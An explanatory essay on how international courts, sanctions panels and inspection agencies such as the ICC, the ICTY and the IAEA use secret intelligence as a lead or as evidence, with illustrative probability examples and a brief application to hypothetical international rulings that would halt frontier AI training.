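# Secret information as a lead and as evidence in international findings, and in rulings on AI training triggers

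## The two uses of secret information

Governments regularly pass secret information to international bodies that determine whether someone has broken a rule. Such a body can use the information as a lead, to decide where to look, whom to ask or what to test. It can also use the information as evidence for a finding, which is a formal conclusion that something is a fact or that a breach took place. Many bodies are fairly free to follow secret leads but may count secret evidence only under certain conditions, or never. The distinction would also matter to a body with the power to halt the training of advanced AI systems.

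Suppose a treaty bans a nerve agent, and an inspectorate checks that member states comply. An intelligence service tells the inspectorate that a chemical works in another country is making the agent in Building 7. The service is the provider, meaning that it supplies the information and sets conditions on its use. It has a satellite photograph and the word of someone who works at the plant. (Satellites, sensors and other tools that a state runs itself to check on treaty partners are called national technical means.) The service will not hand over the photograph at full resolution or name the worker, and it does not want the other government to learn that it has a photograph or a source.

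The inspectorate can use this tip in four ways, and each asks more of the tip than the one before.

1. It can open an inquiry. Someone starts a file and reads what the company has published. If the tip is false, the inspectorate loses a few days.
2. It can direct the inquiry. Analysts buy commercial satellite pictures of Building 7 and ignore the forty other buildings on the site. They ask about purchases of one particular precursor chemical.
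3. It can justify an intrusive step, usually an inspection. A challenge inspection is one that another state requests, at short notice, at a site under suspicion. The works must now let foreigners in, and its government will want to know why.
4. It can ground the finding. The inspectorate concludes that the state broke the treaty, and its reason, wholly or partly, is what the service told it.

A tip is a lead when officials use it to open or direct an inquiry, and evidence when they use it as a basis for the finding. A tip used to justify an inspection is harder to classify. The official relies on it to impose something on somebody, but decides only that the building is worth inspecting. The tip is still a lead at that point, because nobody has counted it towards the finding.

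### What a lead-only rule allows

A lead-only rule lets a body use supplied information to find new evidence but not as evidence itself. Suppose the inspectors follow a tip to Building 7 and swab the drains, and two laboratories find traces of the agent. The inspectorate can show those results to the accused government, whose own chemists can test a share of the same sample. The swabs are replacement evidence, which means the body obtained them for itself by following a lead and can show them to the accused. The finding may rest on them even though nobody would have swabbed that drain without the tip. The rule forbids only direct reliance on the secret, so it is less strict than the rule in some criminal courts, which exclude whatever the police found through an unlawful search.

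Appeals judges at the International Criminal Court applied a rule of this kind in *The Prosecutor v. Thomas Lubanga Dyilo* (2008), a case from the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The prosecutor had collected thousands of documents under promises of confidentiality, and the judges held that the prosecutor could accept material on those terms only to generate new evidence. The prosecutor had objected that the trial judges were inventing two categories of material, "lead" or "springboard" material and real evidence, when the value of a document may become clear only later. The appeals judges replied that the trial judges had allowed for this, because a confidential document can become evidence if its provider consents and the accused sees it in good time. "Lead" and "evidence" therefore describe how a body uses information, and a photograph first used as a lead can later become evidence.

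### Who makes findings, and whom they bind

International courts settle disputes between states or try individuals for offences such as war crimes, and their judgments bind the parties. UN sanctions panels are small groups of outside experts who investigate breaches of Security Council sanctions and report what they find. Inspection agencies, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), visit sites to check whether states are complying with a treaty, and they report to their member governments.

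Only the courts routinely make binding findings. *A Primer on Subsidiary Bodies of Sanctions Committees* (Kapoor, 2024) explains that a panel cannot bind states, and that a committee of Security Council members or the Council itself decides whether to put a name on a sanctions list. Once the Council imposes sanctions, however, every state must apply them, and *Sanctions Committees* (Security Council Report, 2006) says this usually means national laws with criminal penalties. An inspection agency's report also leaves the consequences to governments.

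Panels need secret information from others because they have little power to obtain information themselves. They cannot subpoena anyone, and in 2016 the panel on North Korea reported that about 40% of its requests to states remained unanswered. Panels therefore rely on public sources and whatever cooperative governments choose to share.

### Why the finding gets stricter treatment

The works at Building 7 may have an innocent explanation, such as a pesticide that uses the same precursor. The accused government can produce the invoices only if someone tells it that the charge concerns the precursor. Courts sometimes offer a gist, a summary of secret material meant to let the accused party answer the case, but a gist vague enough to protect the source may be too vague to answer.

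British courts have also faced this problem. The government wanted to deport Karamjit Singh Chahal, a Sikh separatist who sought asylum in 1990, on grounds of national security. An advisory panel reviewed the material against Chahal, but he could not find out what it had seen or what it advised. His court challenge failed because, according to an account in the London Review of Books, the judges could not review the evidence either. In *Al Rawi* (2011), a damages claim by former detainees, the government asked the UK Supreme Court to allow a closed material procedure, in which one side relies on documents and testimony that the other side never sees. Special advocates, lawyers who can see the material, represent the excluded party's interests. The detainees' counsel said that the excluded party could lose, among other things, sight of the other side's evidence, the chance to cross-examine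 its witnesses and a judgment explaining why it lost. The court ruled that judges had no power to hear the secret evidence, New Law Journal reported. The Justice Gap quotes Lord Kerr, one of the judges: "To be truly valuable, evidence must be capable of withstanding challenge."

A provider may also care how the case comes out. In 2012 the Associated Press published a document containing nuclear yield calculations. Officials of a country critical of Iran's nuclear programme had leaked it to strengthen the case for stopping that programme. Hibbs (2012), in *Intel Inside*, reads the episode as just what critics of the IAEA had feared. Russian diplomats were already calling the agency's methods "intelligence-driven", where the agency said "information-driven", and Iran's ambassador adopted the Russian phrase. Russia and Iran had interests of their own, but their complaint holds even against a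 provider who never lies. A service that passes on true reports about its rivals and keeps quiet about its friends shapes which breaches come to light. The political scientists Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, call this "a subtle form of influence".

Secret sources are also hard to test. Hibbs notes that a state will degrade photographs before giving them to the IAEA, which makes them harder to authenticate. In the Lubanga case, the prosecutor had promised not to show many documents even to the judges. More than 200 undisclosed documents might have helped the defence or mattered to its preparation, and the judges halted the trial because they could not tell whether it would be fair.

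Testing secret information sometimes works. In 2003 Mohamed El Baradei, then head of the IAEA, concluded that intelligence about a revived Iraqi nuclear programme was not genuine. His successor, Yukiya Amano, judged intelligence on Iran authentic in 2011. Hibbs treats the agency's credibility in such cases as depending on the director general. It is a lot to ask a government that disagrees and cannot repeat the check to trust that person's judgment.

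Finally, a wrong finding does more harm than a wasted visit. The financier Youssef Kadi's property stayed frozen for over ten years before the EU's highest court struck down the EU measure that implemented a UN listing, a case that *How UN Counterterrorism Sanctions Are Made* calls a landmark. Non-binding findings can also do harm. In 2012 a panel report accused Rwanda of violating an arms embargo, and the United States, the European Union and several European governments suspended aid. Rwanda disputed the allegations but could not stop their release because it had no seat on the Council. Kapoor adds that a panel may name someone, drop the investigation for lack of evidence and never clear the person's name in a later report.

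A secret tip needs a much higher probability of being true to support a finding than to justify a visit. Let F be the harm from acting on a false tip and M the harm from failing to act on a true one. Acting makes sense when the probability that the tip is true exceeds F / (F + M). Suppose that missing a real nerve agent line does 100 units of harm. If a wasted visit does 5, a visit is justified when the tip has more than about a 5% chance of being true. If a false finding does 100, a finding is justified only when the tip is more likely true than false. These numbers are made up, but the two thresholds stay far apart as long as a wasted visit does little harm and a false finding does a lot.

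The harm from a wrong finding does not by itself justify using secret information only as a lead, because a body could instead require stronger secret information before making a finding. The case for excluding even convincing secret information rests on the other problems. Deciders who cannot test a source and have not heard the accused party's answer to it cannot easily tell whether the accusation is 60% or 95% likely to be true.

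### How sure, and on how many sources

The standard of proof is the degree of certainty that a body needs to make a finding. "Beyond reasonable doubt" is the demanding standard used in criminal trials. "Preponderance of evidence" requires only that the claim be more likely true than not. Sanctions panels set their own standards, which vary, and Kapoor cites one author who places them nearer to preponderance.

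Corroboration is support for a claim from a source independent of the first. The UN's lawyers reportedly advise panels to back each allegation with two independent, verifiable sources, though it is unclear how consistently panels do so. In *Resolution 1732 (2006)*, the UN Security Council asked its subsidiary bodies to take note of best practices suggested by a working group, including corroborating findings through credible sources and giving those whom a panel names a right of reply.

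A second secret report adds weight only to the extent that it is independent of the first. Suppose the inspectorate initially puts the chance that Building 7 makes the agent at 10%, and a report like the one it received is four times as likely if the charge is true as if it is false. One report raises the chance to about 31%. A second, independent report of the same quality raises it to 64%, which is past the threshold for preponderance. But if a second intelligence service is only repeating what the same worker told the first, the chance should stay at 31%. An investigator can usually trace such overlap between open sources, but when both services refuse to name their informants, the inspectorate may mistake one source for two.

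### The cost of leaving true information alone

But secret tips are sometimes true, and nobody else may have noticed what they report. Iraq hid a massive nuclear weapons programme from IAEA inspectors, and it came to light only after the 1991 Gulf War. The agency later learned of hidden nuclear activities in Iran, Syria, Egypt and the two Koreas. According to Hibbs, this is why it came to rely less on its own field inspections alone and more on information from others.

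Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, writes that intelligence agencies are better at picking up the first signs of secret cheating, while inspectorates have the legitimacy to go on site and confirm or disprove the allegation. Acton regards sharing between them as risky for both but critical. Carnegie and Carson offer evidence that sharing helps. When the IAEA got better at protecting secrets, states shared more intelligence and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. However, this result concerns protecting secrets, which an agency can do without counting them as evidence, and Acton's argument also supports using intelligence as a lead rather than as evidence.

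Even a body that welcomes leads will face complaints that it follows them too slowly. In 2018 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, told the UN General Assembly that Israel had given the IAEA "hard evidence" of Iranian weapons plans and that months had passed without a new inspection. According to Russia in Global Affairs, Amano replied that the agency sends inspectors only when needed and takes no information "at face value".

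The harder objection concerns cases in which the lead produces nothing that the body can show. Say the inspectors reach Building 7 and find fresh concrete where the drains used to be. If the government had kept them out, the inspectorate might have drawn an adverse inference, a conclusion against a party because it withheld evidence or refused access. But the government let them in, and the concrete could be ordinary building work. The photograph and the worker's account may still be true, but under a lead-only rule they cannot support a finding. If they are true, the people the nerve agent is meant for remain in danger. One of the justices in *Al Rawi* saw a similar danger in civil cases, because a court that strikes out a claim as untriable when the documents are secret is also telling the claimant that "justice cannot be done". The judge would have let claimants in that position choose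 a closed procedure if they preferred it to no trial.

### Training triggers

A training trigger is a capability or event, defined in advance, that obliges developers to halt or limit the training of frontier AI models, the most capable ones. An agreement might name the ability to break into a well-defended computer network without human help. A trigger ruling is a binding finding that developers have reached such a trigger. No international body has the power to make such a ruling today.

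A body with that power would issue binding rulings, as a court does, and would probably have to investigate like an inspectorate. The first report that a model had crossed the line could easily come from a source unable to speak openly, such as an employee who has seen internal test results or an intelligence service watching a rival country's data centres. In the second case, companies in the intelligence service's own country might gain from the halt. A mistaken ruling would stop lawful work, possibly at many companies at once, and a missed trigger would let training continue past the point where the parties had agreed to stop.

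## Accepting secret information and fixing what it may be used for

When the intelligence service offers the inspectorate its photograph of Building 7, the inspectorate has to settle the terms of use before it looks, because they are hard to change afterwards. If officials promise to keep the photograph out of the case, only the service can release them from that promise, and by the time they ask, they may have spent months following up the photograph.

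The inspectorate could refuse the photograph. It would then owe the service nothing, and nobody could accuse it of working from a rival's file, but it might never visit Building 7. It could accept the photograph only as a lead. It could also accept the photograph as a lead but let the service consent later to its use as evidence, which is how most of the written rules work. Or it could accept the photograph as evidence from the start, with limits on what the accused government may see and ask. This last option would give the inspectorate the most material to work with and make the charge hardest for the accused government to answer.

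When the Canadian Security Intelligence Service passes information to the federal police, it sends one of two kinds of letter stating how they may use it. A disclosure letter lets the police use the information to start or steer their own investigation, but not in court. An advisory letter lets them use it in legal proceedings, for instance to apply for a search warrant. Neither letter binds the courts. Under the Canada Evidence Act, a Federal Court judge can order disclosure if the public interest in it outweighs the harm to national security.

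### What a prosecutor at the ICC may promise

The Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court (ICC), contains two rules that let information be used only as a lead. Article 54(3)(e) lets the prosecutor agree not to disclose, at any stage of a case, material that a provider hands over in confidence and solely to generate new evidence. Only the provider can lift the restriction. The provider may be a state, a UN mission or an aid group. The prosecutor may refuse the offer.

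The other rule covers states that the court has asked for help. Under *Rome Statute Art. 93(8)*, such a state may send documents in confidence "when necessary", and the prosecutor may then use them only to generate new evidence. This limit applies because the state sent the documents in confidence, so no separate agreement is needed. The state can later consent to disclosure, on its own initiative or at the prosecutor's request, and the documents can then become evidence in the ordinary way.

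Under Rule 82 of the ICC's *Rules of Procedure and Evidence*, the prosecutor may introduce material obtained under article 54(3)(e) as evidence only if the provider consents and the accused receives "adequate prior disclosure". The judges may not then order anyone to produce further evidence that came from the same provider, or summon the provider or its representative as a witness to obtain it. If a witness presents the material and declines, on grounds of confidentiality, to answer a question about it or its origin, the judges may not compel an answer. The accused can challenge the evidence in every other way.

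These limits let a provider choose which part of its file the court sees. Suppose the service has ten photographs of Building 7, taken on different days. Each day, a plant that makes nerve agent has an 80% chance of looking suspicious from above, and an innocent plant has a 20% chance. If someone picks one photograph at random and it looks suspicious, it carries the same weight as the single report in the earlier example and raises a 10% suspicion to about 31%. But if the service goes through all ten and releases one that looks suspicious, the court learns only that at least one of the ten photographs looked suspicious. That would almost always happen at a guilty plant, but also about 89% of the time at an innocent one, so the suspicion should rise only from 10% to about 11%.

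The figures are invented and treat each day as independent, but they show how much depends on how the service chose the photograph. Under Rule 82 the judges cannot order production of the other nine. They can ask a witness how the service made its choice, but the witness can decline to answer. At most, the judges can give the photograph less weight or exclude it.

### The Yugoslavia tribunal's Rule 70

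Rule 82 closely resembles the older Rule 70 of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), which the Security Council set up in 1993 to try war crimes. According to the ICTY's *Decision on the Interpretation and Application of Rule 70* (2002), the tribunal added paragraph (B) in October 1994. This paragraph covers information that the prosecutor receives in confidence and uses solely to generate new evidence. The prosecutor may not disclose the information or its origin without the provider's consent, and may never put it in evidence without first disclosing it to the accused.

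The tribunal added most of the rule's other paragraphs a year later. Paragraphs (C) and (D) impose the same limits on judges as Rule 82, and paragraph (E) preserves the accused's right to challenge the evidence in other respects. Paragraph (G) lets judges exclude evidence if the need for a fair trial substantially outweighs its value as proof. Rule 82 has no such paragraph, so ICC judges must rely on their general power over evidence. Paragraph (F), added in 1997, lets the defence receive information on the same protected terms.

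The 2002 decision came from the trial of Slobodan Milošević, the former Yugoslav president. The prosecution wanted to call an official of a government whose name is redacted in the public version. The trial judges held that Rule 70 did not cover the official's testimony, partly because the prosecution could have found the witness on its own and partly because the testimony only supported what it already had. They ordered similar protections anyway, but the government still asked for a review. It complained that the judges had removed protection from information it had already handed over, which made Rule 70 "a dead letter".

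The appeals judges sided with the government. They held that a chamber may ask only whether the provider gave the information in confidence, and that the prosecutor's "mere assertion" can be enough to establish this. The rule applies even if the prosecutor could have found the same information elsewhere. The provider also doesn't have to intend the information purely as a lead, because paragraph (B) depends on how the prosecutor has used it. A government can therefore hand over a document hoping it will eventually be used in court and still have the rule's protection in the meantime.

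A provider needs this predictability because it has to decide whether to share information before it knows how the judges will assess it. Another chamber of the tribunal had found it "almost impossible to envisage" the tribunal doing its work without such guarantees. But the test doesn't establish whether the information is true or whether it needed to be secret. The judges don't consider those questions until someone offers the information as evidence, when the accused can see it and the judges can exclude it.

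Later rulings widened the protection. The IRMCT's *Disclosure under Rule 70*, a digest by the body that took over the tribunal's remaining work, includes a 2004 ruling in the case of Naser Orić. The appeals judges held that the defence may ask permission to promise confidentiality before it has the information, just as the prosecution can. In 2007, in the case of Momčilo Krajišnik, they held that the accused in another case may not receive Rule 70 material unless the provider consents, even if a party has already used the material as evidence in an earlier trial. A provider's consent in one case therefore does not extend to others.

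Judges can also turn down a provider's terms. Wesley Clark, a retired American general, commanded NATO's forces during the 1999 Kosovo war. In 2007 the prosecution wanted to add Clark to its witness list on conditions the provider had set. The IRMCT's *Interaction between Rules 89(D) and 70(G)* summarises the dispute. The prosecution argued that the trial judges should have heard Clark first and considered excluding the testimony afterwards. The appeals judges disagreed. They held that the limits that paragraphs (C) and (D) place on judges did not change the analysis when a chamber was still deciding whether to admit a witness on those terms.

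This time the defence wanted Clark's testimony, in the trial of Hashim Thaçi, Kosovo's former president, and three others before a special Kosovo court in The Hague. According to Telegrafi's *It is limited to specified topics*, the United States authorised the testimony on condition that Clark kept to certain subjects, including the 1999 Rambouillet peace conference and the role of the Kosovo Liberation Army. Neither side opposed the conditions, and the judges let the defence add the testimony to its list. Such limits are easier to accept when the opposing side does not think it needs to ask the forbidden questions.

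### When the lead helps the accused

A lead-only promise is designed mainly for information that points towards guilt. But the service's file on Building 7 might also contain a second report in which the same worker describes an ordinary pesticide line. A prosecutor who holds such a file has promised the provider to keep it secret, but Article 67(2) of the Rome Statute requires the prosecutor to disclose to the defence any evidence that tends to show innocence, reduce guilt or undermine the prosecution's case. If the provider will not consent to disclosure, the prosecutor cannot both keep the promise and comply with Article 67(2).

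The trial judges suspended the Lubanga case on 13 June 2008 because prosecutors had not disclosed secret documents from the United Nations and others. The prosecutors admitted that some of the documents favoured Lubanga, according to IWPR's *Lubanga Trial Hangs in the Balance*. In the ICC's *Decision on the consequences of non-disclosure of exculpatory materials*, the judges held that it would be "wholly wrong" to begin or continue a trial that was bound to end in a finding of unfairness.

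The ICC's *Judgment on the appeal of the Prosecutor* (2008) upheld the suspension that October and set out how to avoid a repeat. The prosecutor must accept confidential material only on terms that let the trial judges read it. The trial judges then decide whether the defence would normally be entitled to it. They must respect the promise of confidentiality and cannot order disclosure if the provider refuses, but they can look for a substitute and can stop the case if none is good enough. The providers eventually let the trial judges read the documents, and the trial opened in January 2009.

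The Special Tribunal for Lebanon, which tried people accused of assassinating the former prime minister Rafik Hariri in 2005, kept the documents away from its judges. Rule 118 of its *Rules of Procedure and Evidence*, as it stood in February 2012, covers information that someone gives the prosecutor in confidence and that affects the security interests of a state or an international body. The prosecutor may not disclose the information or where it came from unless the provider agrees, but the rule does not require the prosecutor to use it solely as a lead.

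If the information may help the accused, the prosecutor must go back to the provider and seek consent to disclose it. The provider might allow full disclosure, or only let the prosecutor tell the accused that the information exists. It might also accept a summary, a redacted copy, a formal admission of the relevant facts or similar information from another source. The prosecutor must then promptly give the accused whatever the provider has approved.

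If the provider refuses all of this, the prosecutor notifies the pre-trial judge, who prepares the case but does not try it. The notice explains what the prosecutor did to get consent and why the defence would normally be entitled to the information. It also lists measures that might make up for the secrecy, including dropping a charge. It must leave out the information itself and anything that points to its source. The pre-trial judge must therefore choose a remedy without seeing the information, and any appeal judges work under the same restriction.

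Rule 119 helps somewhat by letting either side ask the tribunal's president to appoint a special counsel, a lawyer who reads the withheld material and advises the pre-trial judge on what would be fair. The president chooses from a confidential list of people whom the provider has approved. The special counsel consults the prosecutor before giving advice, but the rule does not mention consulting the defence. The special counsel would probably notice a document that names another suspect, but could easily miss a date or place name that matters only because of an alibi the defence has not yet revealed.

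If the provider agrees to let its information be used as evidence, judges at the Lebanon tribunal face the same limits as judges at the ICC and the Yugoslavia tribunal. They may still exclude the evidence to keep the trial fair. The accused gets copies of the prosecution's exhibits, or access to them, at least six weeks before the pre-trial conference.

Under the Lebanon rules, a promise of confidentiality determines whether the pre-trial judge can read a document held by the prosecutor that touches on a state's security. If the prosecutor received the document without such a promise, Rule 117 lets the judge read it. If nothing can make up for withholding it, the prosecutor must disclose it or else amend or withdraw the charges it relates to. The judge cannot read the document or order its disclosure if the prosecutor received it under a promise of confidentiality.

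The ICC's solution looks safer for the accused, because it does not leave the search for helpful material to the prosecutor and a lawyer the provider has approved. The prosecutor also loses some leads under it, since a service that trusts the prosecutor may not trust three judges and their staff. The Lebanon rules would probably attract more information, but they require a judge to decide what is fair with very little information.

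### The softer standard for UN panels

UN sanctions panels have no rule as strict as any of these. The closest is the working group report (S/2006/997) that the Security Council took up in Resolution 1732. In paragraphs 21 to 28, the working group asks panels to check confidential information against independent, verifiable sources. It also allows a panel to attribute information to an "official but confidential" source. So once a panel has found support elsewhere for a government's secret information, it can count that information towards a finding without naming the government.

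A court operating under Rule 82 could not do this without the provider's consent and disclosure to the accused. The panel standard relies instead on corroboration and on the right of reply, which the working group also recommended. But someone replying to an allegation from an "official but confidential" source does not know which government supplied it, and so cannot tell whether that government might hold a grudge. The standard is also not binding. The UN Security Council adopted the resolution unanimously, but the resolution only took note of the working group's methods "with interest", and no judge can strike out an allegation if a panel ignores them.

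Some panels had set themselves demanding standards before the working group reported. Ricart (2008), in *Due Process of Law in the Fact-Finding Work*, describes the panel that investigated sanctions against UNITA, the Angolan rebel movement. The panel's March 2000 report accused the serving presidents of Burkina Faso and Togo, among others. The panel stated that it used only information that more than one trusted source had confirmed. For political leaders, it required direct evidence backed by at least two other credible sources.

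The panel acknowledged that these standards had kept it from mentioning some important participants, and it offered to pass its information about them to a follow-up body. The Security Council created one with five experts, who used the panel's report as a starting point, pursued the leads it had left open and put allegations to the people concerned. Information too weak for the panel's findings thus became a lead for its successor. No rule required this, but it is a sensible way to treat unconfirmed information.

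The panel drew criticism despite having strict standards on paper. It relied heavily on videotaped interviews with UNITA defectors, and Human Rights Watch complained that it never arranged a full transcript of the tapes, which ran to more than fifteen hours. Alex Vines, who had served on the Liberia panel, wrote that this panel left Zambia out of its report for fear of giving Angola a pretext to invade. As Ricart notes, the report had only four paragraphs on the panel's methods and evidentiary standards, so readers had little basis for judging such complaints.

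The *Compendium* of the High Level Review of United Nations Sanctions records that representatives of expert groups wanted clear public methods in some areas, including standards of evidence, though some still pointed to the 2006 report as useful guidance. The representatives expected states to share more information if those states felt secure in dealing with the panels. The Yugoslavia tribunal had reasoned similarly about Rule 70.

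### The dispute over intake at the IAEA

At the IAEA, the argument is about whether there is any proper procedure at all. Tariq Rauf, a former Canadian diplomat, and Robert Kelley, a former American nuclear weapons scientist, both worked in the agency's secretariat in the years after 2003. In *IAEA Intelligence Acquisition Practices*, Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the agency, quotes their conclusion that it has "no transparent process" for being supplied with intelligence or confirming that it is authentic. Jenkins shares their concern.

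Rauf and Kelley write that a government usually gives its documents or files to a special assistant in the director general's office or to the deputy director general in charge of inspections, or holds a closed briefing at its embassy. There is no established process for then presenting the information to the accused state or the Board of Governors, the group of member states that oversees the agency. They also warned against letting the agency become a "feedback loop" that tells intelligence services whether their information was right. A service might well submit a doubtful report just to learn whether it was correct.

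Russia went further in October 2014, when its representative on the Board, Grigory Berdennikov, wanted the agency to disclose the origin of any information it used, apart from what its own inspections produced, and to defend that information in an open discussion at the Board. He accepted that the agency's staff may use information from third parties, including private individuals as well as governments. But he objected that member states had to trust the staff's choice of what to believe, even though interested parties often make false allegations to put pressure on a state.

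The IAEA had described its practice two months earlier in its *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014). Third-party information makes up a very small part of what the agency holds. States submit around 700,000 entries a year through their nuclear accounting reports alone, and inspections produce much of the rest. Staff with the relevant expertise assess whether each item is accurate and credible, and some third-party information has failed that test. If they decide to follow up an item, they always approach the state concerned first. The agency promised to validate every item before using it and to analyse it thoroughly before acting on it. Amano gave Israel much the same assurance in 2018, saying that the agency takes nothing at face value.

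That answers the charge of carelessness but does little to reassure a state that distrusts the people doing the checking. Jenkins writes that there is no proof the intelligence on Iran was fabricated, but that doubts about it are reasonable because some governments had motives to fabricate it. Iran never saw the material in full. Hibbs, who was more sympathetic to the agency, credited it with a system for processing and protecting outside information, but still thought governments would cooperate only if they trusted how it handled that information.

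The Yugoslavia tribunal's judges checked even less when information arrived. They could do so because the accused would see anything that later became evidence. The IAEA has no comparable second stage. According to the IAEA's *Information collection and evaluation*, staff validate third-party information, then analyse it and compare it with everything else they have. The resulting evaluation of the state is the basis for the agency's annual conclusions. Secret information can therefore pass from lead to evidence without anyone outside the agency noticing, and the staff's own checks have to take the place of a trial's disclosure and cross-examination.

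Russia's remedy would create a second stage, but it would also drive away many providers of information. An intelligence service is unlikely to share a report from someone inside Building 7 if the agency must tell the Board where the report came from. Rauf and Kelley proposed borrowing a procedure from the organisations that oversee the chemical weapons and nuclear test ban treaties. A state that suspects another of cheating presents its information to an executive council, and the accused state can answer before the council decides whether an inspection goes ahead. The accuser has to come forward, which a government protecting a source may be unwilling to do. The IAEA could meet much of Russia's complaint without losing such governments' information if it kept taking that information privately as leads and required an open hearing only before counting it towards a finding.

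## Acting on a lead: when it justifies an inspection

The procedure that Rauf and Kelley wanted the IAEA to borrow exists in two versions. Under the nuclear test-ban treaty, inspectors can go only if a council of member states votes to send them, while under the Chemical Weapons Convention they go unless its council votes to stop them. An accusing government can start either procedure with information from its own intelligence services. Under both treaties, whether anyone broke the rules is decided only after the inspection.

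### Thirty votes to start

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty dates from 1996 but is not in force, because some of the 44 states that must ratify it have not done so. It forbids every nuclear explosion and provides for a worldwide network of sensors to detect them. *Article IV*, a United States government commentary on the treaty's verification rules, explains that a request for an inspection may rest on data from this network, on technical information from national technical means (a country's own satellites and sensors), or on both. Some negotiators wanted to exclude national technical means, because the few countries with the best equipment might use it selectively, but the United States insisted on including them. A satellite photograph could therefore support a request, but a test-site worker's account apparently could not, because it is not technical information.

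The accusing state must say roughly where and when the explosion took place and hand over all the data behind its request. The director-general of the treaty organisation passes the request to the accused state within six hours and to all other members within 24. The accused state has 72 hours to explain itself. The 51-member Executive Council must decide on the request within 96 hours of receiving it. If the director-general takes the full six hours and the accused state the full 72, the council has 18 hours left to consider the answer.

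These deadlines were a compromise. Some governments wanted the accused state to answer, and experts to assess the answer, before the council took up the matter. Others feared that short-lived traces of an explosion would fade in the meantime. The treaty lets the council work towards a decision while it waits for the state's answer.

Negotiators also disagreed about the vote. Some favoured a "red light" system, in which an inspection goes ahead unless the council stops it. Others wanted a "green light" system, in which the council must first approve it, perhaps by two thirds. They agreed to require 30 votes in favour, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against.

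*Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (Chalmers and Wingo, 2024) explains why a government with secret evidence may struggle to find 30 votes. It may be unwilling to share evidence that would show how it collects intelligence, and if it does share, other governments may not understand or trust the evidence. The sensor network reliably detects all but the smallest explosions, so secret evidence would probably matter most for very small ones, when other governments have the least shared data to check it against. Chalmers and Wingo also cite the US National Academy of Sciences, which conceded that the council might demand so much evidence that it never calls an inspection.

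If the council approves, the team must arrive within six days of the original request and start with the least intrusive methods. It reports within 25 days, and the inspection then continues unless a majority of the council votes to end it. Drilling for radioactive samples needs a separate majority vote. If the request was frivolous or abusive, the council may charge the accuser for the preparations, or suspend its right to request inspections or to sit on the council.

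Paragraph 35 of the article limits the inspection to clarifying whether a nuclear explosion took place and gathering facts that might help to identify who was responsible. The team's report describes what it did, what it found and how much access it had, but gives no opinion on whether the state broke the treaty. The organisation's permanent staff, the technical secretariat, may not state such conclusions either. Member governments judge compliance for themselves, and the council reviews the report. Any measures against a violator need a two-thirds majority, or 34 votes in the council. That is only four more than the 30 needed to start an inspection, so the separation between deciding to inspect and deciding on measures depends mainly on the council waiting for the inspectors' facts.

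### Three quarters to stop

*Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* of the Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member request a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory. The director-general checks that the request is in the required form, and preparations begin. The accused state may get as little as 12 hours' notice before the team arrives. The council can stop the inspection within 12 hours of receiving the request, but only if three quarters of all its members vote that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the convention's scope. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in that decision.

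In 2002 the council had 41 members, so stopping an inspection took 31 votes. If 15 members of a council favoured an inspection, ten opposed it and the rest abstained, it would go ahead under the Chemical Weapons Convention but not under the test-ban treaty. Most governments would rather not take sides between an accuser and an accused, so the rule on abstentions could easily decide whether an inspection happens.

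The convention also seems to let an accuser withhold more of its intelligence than the test-ban treaty does. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) describes an expert workshop that worked through an invented case much like Building 7. An American doctor had met a chemical worker who said that his plant made "gas warfare agents", but she did not know his name. The United States had also intercepted a telephone call about missing ingredients and had infrared images of unusual work at night. The request in the exercise named the country, the airport of arrival, the site, the alleged violations and an American observer, but it included none of this intelligence. Article IX requires the accuser to provide "all appropriate information" behind its concern, which is less strict than the test-ban treaty's call for all the data.

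Despite the low bar, nobody had used the power when Tucker wrote, more than five years after the convention took effect in April 1997. The United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violations but had not requested an inspection there. Tucker expected any decision to use the power to depend partly on political considerations, the need to protect intelligence sources and fear of a retaliatory request.

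No member appears to have requested a challenge inspection since. A low bar for requesting one helps only if some government is willing to make the accusation openly. After the nerve agent attack on Sergei and Yulia Skripal in England in 2018, Britain questioned Russia through diplomatic channels. After the poisoning of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2020, 45 states used Article IX only to send Russia written questions.

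### North Korea, 1992 to 1993

Under the IAEA's agreements with states, the inspectorate itself can ask for a "special inspection" if the information a state has provided is not adequate for the agency to do its job. If the state refuses, the Board of Governors can declare access "essential and urgent". The agency first tried to use this power at an undeclared site in North Korea.

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1985, but its inspection agreement took effect only in April 1992. In May it gave the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) a list of its nuclear material and plants. According to *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (Fischer, 1997), North Korea showed the agency less than 100 grams of plutonium and said this was all it had separated, in a single operation in 1990, from damaged reactor fuel.

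Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and of the waste left over from making it. A former IAEA official recalls in PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards* that the North Koreans readily allowed this because they did not know how much the agency's new methods could reveal. By July the results pointed to several operations, not the one North Korea had declared. The waste and the plutonium did not match, which implied that North Korea had plutonium it had not declared and waste it had not shown. Hans Blix, who then headed the agency, compared the two to mismatched gloves in a briefing to the Security Council published by the IAEA (1993). The analysis could not show whether grams or kilograms were missing.

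The mismatch made the agency much more interested in information from another government about possible waste sites at the Nyongbyon nuclear centre. Waste is much harder to hide than plutonium, because a few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist but each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. Samples of the waste could help show how much plutonium North Korea had made.

In September 1992 North Korea let agency officials visit two sites. One had nothing to do with nuclear work, and the agency dropped it. The other looked like a one-storey building containing military equipment. Later, satellite pictures taken during its construction showed a lower storey, since hidden under landscaping, that looked designed for nuclear waste. Pictures from that autumn showed earth being piled over another suspected waste site and trees planted on it. Its layout resembled that of a waste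 site near Baghdad that the agency already knew. Fischer says the pictures came from the United States.

The agency asked for an informal visit to both places. North Korea objected that they were military sites and that the agency had used a third party's information. The agency replied that its own samples had cast doubt on the declaration, so it could not ignore the information. On 9 February 1993 Blix formally requested a special inspection. Later that month the Board met in closed session, heard about the samples and saw the satellite pictures. On 25 February, without a vote, it declared access essential and urgent and asked Blix to report back within a month.

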